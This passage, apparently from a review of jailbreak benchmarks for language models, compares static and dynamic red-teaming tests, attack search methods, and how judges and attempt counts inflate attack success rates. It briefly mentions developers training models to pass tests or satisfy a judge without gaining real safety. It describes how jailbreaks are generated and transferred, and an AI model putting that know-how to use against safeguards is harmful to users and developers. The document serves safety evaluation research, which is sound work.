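To limit misuse and keep the benchmark useful for longer, MLCommons withholds the names of the attacks, the altered prompts, the code and the details of the judge. A tested collection of working attacks would save attackers effort, and nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Developers who knew the prompts could also train models to refuse them without making the models safer in general, or, if they knew the judge, tune replies to satisfy it. The team limited this release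 to open-weight models partly so that it could control who kept the prompts. Authorised auditors can inspect the withheld material, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code.

Keeping the final prompts secret slows the ageing that happens when developers train on the test itself, but it does less against other kinds. Developers can prepare without seeing those prompts, because the attacks come from published research and community reports and the original requests come from a public practice set. Attackers will also keep inventing methods that the secret test doesn't include.

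### Saturated scores and fresh requests

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of saturation. It compares scores on a fixed leaderboard with scores on newly generated tests of safety, security and privacy. For the safety tests, a language model wrote new harmful prompts based on a database of real incidents involving AI and algorithms, and some prompts were then reworded. SSP-Bench varies the requests, which h4rm3l does not, so it tests the wider case for dynamic benchmarks but offers little evidence about combining attacks.

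The best and worst of 24 models were 14.1 points apart on the fixed safety tests and 47.7 points apart on the new prompts. Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.8% on the fixed tests but responded safely to 51.7% of the new prompts.

Some of the extra spread arose because Deniz and colleagues chose difficult prompts on which models disagreed. But when they drew prompts at random from the same pool, 85% of model pairs still differed by more than one point, compared with 94% for the chosen set. The final selection therefore had a fairly small effect, although the generator had already received feedback about which prompts were too easy.

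The size of the spread is less certain than its existence. Two tables in the paper give Gemma-3-27B safety scores of 85.5% and 13.5%, apparently for the same benchmark and judge. In the second table, the highest and lowest model scores are 86 points apart under that judge and 25 under another. All of these spreads exceed the 14.1-point spread in the fixed scores, which therefore look compressed. More detailed claims, such as the finding that larger Gemma-3 models are less safe than smaller ones, need more caution.

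Fresh prompts changed the ranking of models less than the headline result suggests. Deniz and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was −0.016 between the fixed leaderboard and the ranking on fresh prompts, so the two seemed unrelated.

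The old and new rankings agreed less when all nine fixed tests were averaged, mostly because the tests measured two different things. Seven measured whether models refuse harmful requests, and two measured whether their output contains harmful language. A model that refuses a lot can do well on the first kind and badly on the second. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, which means the rankings agreed on about five out of six pairs of models. The 95% confidence interval, 0.478 to 0.841, is wide but well above zero.

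A second leaderboard, HELM Safety, gave a similar result. Across ten models, its HarmBench scores had a τ of 0.644 with the fresh prompts, which means the two ordered about 82% of model pairs the same way. HarmBench's requests date from early 2024, yet they still ranked much newer models in roughly the right order.

These results weaken the strongest claims against static benchmarks. A fixed test can badly understate how often models fail and still rank them reasonably well, provided it measures one thing and the models' scores are not all nearly the same. An old refusal test may therefore still help someone choose between two models, but estimating how often a model will fail requires new test material, and even then the estimate depends heavily on the judge.

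## Whether changing tests can be compared, and other ways to keep a test current

When two models get different scores on the same prompts, the prompts can't be the reason. Tests that generate attacks for each model lack this advantage. Suppose the attacks generated for model A succeed 80% of the time, and those generated for model B succeed 60% of the time. Model B may be safer, or the search may have found weaker attacks against it.

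The h4rm3l experiments show that results can depend heavily on the length of the search. The mean ASR of the 20 best attacks passed 80% in under 10 rounds on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but took more than 60 rounds to do so on Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B. If every search had stopped at round 10, only the first two models would have been above 80%, though all four eventually passed it.

Their published benchmark avoids the worst of this problem, because they pooled the attacks found on all six models and ran every attack on every model. But anyone who adds a seventh model will test it only with attacks found on other models. The new model may then look safer than it is, since including attacks found on the model itself raised the highest attack success rate by 8 to 20 points for three of the original six.

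Two models can sometimes be compared even when they are tested with different prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. Two ASRs are comparable if the two probabilities mean the same thing and the test measures both accurately. For example, a tester could compare how often a search with a set number of attempts gets a harmful answer from each model, even if the search ends up with different prompts. For a fair comparison, the tester would need to use the same budget, starting examples and judge for both models, and run the search several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

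### Scoring models by the effort needed to break them

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), who support dynamic testing, concede in *GuardVal* that results from different dynamic test sets cannot settle which of two models is more robust, because one set may be harder. In their system, one model writes prompts to attack another during the evaluation, revising the prompt after reading each reply. A further step pushes the attacker to change direction when its revisions become repetitive. The result is the number of rounds the attacker needs to succeed.

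To correct for differences in difficulty, GuardVal makes each of eight models attack all the others. A model's score is

OSV(A) = average over B of [ R(B, A) − R(A, B) ]

where R(B, A) is the number of rounds model B needs to break model A. A model scores well if it holds out for a long time and breaks others quickly.

Counting rounds is a sensible way to measure effort, but the second term rewards skill at attacking, which is not a safety property. On the misinformation tests, Llama 2 7B lasted 40.3 rounds in total and GPT-4 lasted 38.3, but GPT-4 ranked first because it needed fewer rounds to break the other models. Even the two-round gap is doubtful, because the two models' figures as defenders are identical for seven of the eight attackers, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

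GuardVal also presents its ranking as inconsistent with that of TrustLLM, an older static benchmark, but none of the five models in both rankings moved by more than one place.

### One shared set, renewed from time to time

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, argue for giving all models the same prompts. They point out that attack searches often run with unequal amounts of computing, and that small changes in settings can greatly alter the results. A shared set of prompts removes both problems and makes a test easier to reproduce. It also takes less computing, because the search runs only once.

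Their method has five steps:

1. Take a list of harmful requests, in this case 200 from HarmBench.
2. Run several existing attack methods against a few development models, and put all the resulting prompts in a pool. The team used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.
3. Try each prompt on all the development models, and keep the 500 that work on the most models.
4. Freeze those 500 prompts and run them on every model under evaluation.
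5. Later, repeat the process with newer attacks and development models to produce a new version.

The selected prompts worked on models that had not been used to build the set. Their mean ASR across ten such models was 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts drawn at random from the same pool and 18.4% for plain HarmBench requests. A version with multi-turn conversations reached 78.1%. In a wider test on 13 models, including larger, newer and specialised ones, ten had a higher ASR than the development models' average.

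A test with a high ASR can still be poor at telling models apart. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The most effective set separated 71.1% of pairs, fewer than the random selection (86.7%) or even the plain requests (75.6%). Most of its prompts broke most models, so it was close to saturation. The set chosen by another rule, which picks the best prompts for each request in turn, separated 84.4% of pairs with a mean ASR of 73.3%, so it is probably better for comparing models than the most effective set.

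Renewing the test seems to preserve the ranking of models fairly well. When the team built a new set without any of the original prompts, the old and new rankings of ten models had a Kendall's τ of 0.822, which means they agreed on about 91% of pairs of models. But both sets came from the same attack methods and development models. A set built a year later from new attacks could differ much more, and its scores would not be on the same scale as the old ones. Someone would have to run both versions on some of the same models to link their scores.

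### What a shared set can miss

Doumbouya and colleagues' finding that attacks often transfer poorly also weighs against this approach, since a shared list can miss a model's own weaknesses. Jailbreak Distillation's success on new models is compatible with that finding because the two teams selected for different things. The h4rm3l synthesizer keeps attacks that work on one target, while Jailbreak Distillation keeps prompts that work on several models, so its prompts transfer better. The same rule discards prompts that exploit a weakness in only one model, so a shared set built this way is good at measuring weaknesses that models have in common but bad at finding unusual ones.

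*Jailbreak Distillation* states in its text that every evaluation model had an attack success rate above 60%, but one of its tables gives 7.0% for a variant of Llama 3 8B. That model may resist jailbreaks in general, or it may resist only the kinds that worked on the four development models. Testing with the shared set can't show which explanation is right, but a search aimed at that model might.

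Jailbreak Foundry, the system that rebuilds published attacks from their papers, provides more recent evidence of unusual weaknesses. One AI agent plans the code, a second writes it and a third checks it against the plan, which takes 28.2 minutes per attack on average. After checking the 30 rebuilt attacks against their published results, Fang and colleagues ran them all on ten models with the same AdvBench requests and judge, GPT-4o.

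OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had a mean attack success rate of 9.13%, and half the attacks never worked on it. But one succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51.1%. Success rates against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%, depending on the attack. A short list of attacks used for every model could easily have missed the ones that worked, and an average over all 30 doesn't show them.

Jailbreak Foundry is therefore a compromise. It tests all models with the same methods, many of which adapt their prompts to the target. But it can add only published attacks and, unlike h4rm3l, does not search for new combinations. It also reproduces attacks less well without their original code. In a test on five attacks, the mean ASR was 86.3% when the agents could read the code and 66.5% when they had only the paper. An attack may therefore fail because it was copied poorly, particularly if nobody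 has released the code.

### Why identical prompts are not enough

Freezing the prompts doesn't make scores comparable if testers judge the replies differently or allow different numbers of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results in three ways. The simplest was keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second used a trained classifier, and the third used a Qwen3 model to judge whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was specific and convincing.

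The measures differed most on attacks that translate the request into languages with few speakers online. These attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. They ranked first of the eight attacks by the first two measures and last by the third. The team read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 had translated the request back into English instead of answering it.

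The Qwen3 judge is not always stricter than the classifier. A fiction-based attack scored 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under Qwen3. Nobody has checked Qwen3 against human labels in this setting, so the study shows that the choice of judge affects the scores but not which judge is right.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

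1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.01 and K = 90, this is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. An attack that almost always fails can therefore have a high ASR if the tester counts a request as broken after a single success. Real attempts are rarely independent and some requests are harder than others, so the formula is only a guide.

Nguyen and colleagues showed the effect on Llama 2 by sending each of the 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. None succeeded on the first try. After 100 tries, half had produced at least one reply that the Qwen3 judge counted as harmful, though one author who read the replies informally put the figure at about 42%.

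They also compared the fiction-based attack with one that repeatedly rewords the request. The rewording attack did better, by 64% to 32%, when it could draw up to 25 replies and the fiction-based attack only one. With a limit of five replies each, it did worse, by 16% to 66%. The change also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. They don't claim the differences are statistically significant.

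Chouldechova and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in an earlier comparison. An attack that varied the model's sampling settings had an attack success rate of 89%, against 31% for one that used an optimised string of characters. But the first attack had 392 attempts per request, while the second had one. Even a 1% chance of success per attempt would give a success rate of about 98% over 392 independent attempts.

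Repeated attempts also complicate proposals to test more versions of each attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) recommends reporting the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds, alongside the success rate of the best single version. On Mistral-7B, the best of three templates for PAIR succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. For an encoding attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the best of 36 settings succeeded on 17%, and at least one of the 36 succeeded on 43%.

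The paper presents this as evidence that different settings expose different weaknesses, but it could also result from making 36 attempts. The average setting succeeded 2.69% of the time. At that rate, 36 independent attempts would succeed at least once on about 63% of requests, if all the requests were equally difficult. To show that variety helps, a study would have to compare 36 settings with 36 repeats of the best one. The same control would be useful for h4rm3l, whose case depends on variety.

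Even with the same prompts and number of attempts, a judge can create a false difference between models. If α is the true success rate, the expected ASR is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second. The measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. A check of overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, so testers need to check the judge on each model separately. The human check of h4rm3l's judge covered only about 20 replies per model, too few to detect a difference of this kind.

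### Training on the failures that a test finds

A dynamic benchmark can also supply training data. Developers fix the failures it reveals, testers look for new ones, and the cycle repeats. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) study whether this leads to steady improvement. They model a classification task in which a perfect classifier exists. In each round, developers train a classifier whose error on the current data is at most ε. Annotators then find all its mistakes on the target task, and the organisers add these to the data. The final system takes a majority vote of the classifiers from every round.

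Three rounds can greatly lower the limit on the error rate. If the starting data match the target task, the first classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of cases. Its mistakes make up half of the second round's data, so the second classifier can repeat at most a share 2ε of them. Both are therefore wrong on at most 2ε² of cases. A majority vote of the three classifiers fails only when at least two are wrong together, and adding the limits for the three possible pairs gives at most 11ε². If ε is 1%, the limit falls from 1% to 0.11%.

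After that, progress can stall. Each new batch of mistakes dilutes the earlier ones, so a later classifier can repeat old mistakes and still have a low error on the current data. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds there are cases in which the final error is at least ε²/8. This worst-case result rules out a guarantee of further progress but doesn't show that progress must stop. In their simulations on an image dataset and a language dataset, the error leveled off above zero, even though zero was achievable. A more complicated design, with nine rounds in three groups, improves the guarantee to a multiple of ε³.

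Wrong labels make things worse. If enough of the labels are random, most of the classifier's mistakes that annotators collect will eventually be mislabelled cases, because no classifier can get those right consistently. A jailbreak search has a similar weakness if it collects its judge's false alarms.

The theorem matters little for a one-off audit with h4rm3l, because the target model doesn't change during the search and the aim is to find failures, not to train a better model. It matters more to a developer who repeatedly trains a model on the attacks h4rm3l finds and then runs h4rm3l again. Even then it is only a warning, because a chatbot is not a majority vote of classifiers and no search finds every failure.

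In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran such a cycle for 20 rounds on the Dynabench platform. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. One group of workers wrote examples without seeing a model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 examples per round about the same ten paragraphs.

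For the first four rounds, the ordinary examples produced the most accurate model. By round 20, the model trained on examples from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary examples. Experts had written the test used for this comparison without trying to fool any model. The model trained on the third group's examples scored 84.4% on it, compared with 93.2% for people. So gains can continue well past three rounds, which is consistent with a worst-case theorem.

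The improvement did not carry over to two other test sets, where all the models did about equally well. Each example written to fool a model also cost about twice as much. Wallace and colleagues studied reading comprehension, not refusals, but their result gives developers a reason to test a retrained model on kinds of attack that were not in its training data.

### Choosing between the remedies

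The case for auditing a single model with a targeted search is strong, because the aim is to find its weaknesses and comparability matters less. A shared set is easier to defend for ranking models. Zhang and colleagues say their Jailbreak Distillation does not replace red-teaming. A search can also take many more prompts. The h4rm3l search sent each model more than 8,000 on average, while a frozen set of 500 single-turn prompts needs 500 replies from each new model.

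The risk of misuse is harder to compare, because nobody has measured how much any of these systems would help an attacker. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system makes known attacks easier to run at scale. A public set of prompts chosen to work on many models could be at least as useful. Secret sets, such as the one MLCommons maintains, reduce this risk but require outsiders to trust the organiser.

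The table compares the four approaches. Its ratings for misuse are judgments. Automatic addition is partly a plan, since Fang and colleagues have not yet built the continuous updates and versioned releases they propose.

| Approach | Coverage | Comparability | Cost | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-model generation | Can find weaknesses peculiar to one model, within the limits of the search | Weak unless budgets, starting examples and judges match | High for every model and every new version | High: produces new working attacks on current models |
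| Renewed fixed sets | Good for weaknesses that models share, poor for unusual ones | Good within a version; versions need models in common to link them | High to build, low for each model tested | High if public, because the prompts work on many models |
| Secret versioned sets | Limited to attacks the organiser knew when building the version | Good within a version, but outsiders cannot easily check it | High for the organiser, who must also guard the set and arrange audits | Low unless the set leaks |
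| Automatic addition of published attacks | Broad and fairly current, but misses unpublished attacks | Good between models on the same version; attacks may have unequal budgets | About half an hour to add an attack, plus a run on every model | Moderate: the methods are public, but working code saves effort |
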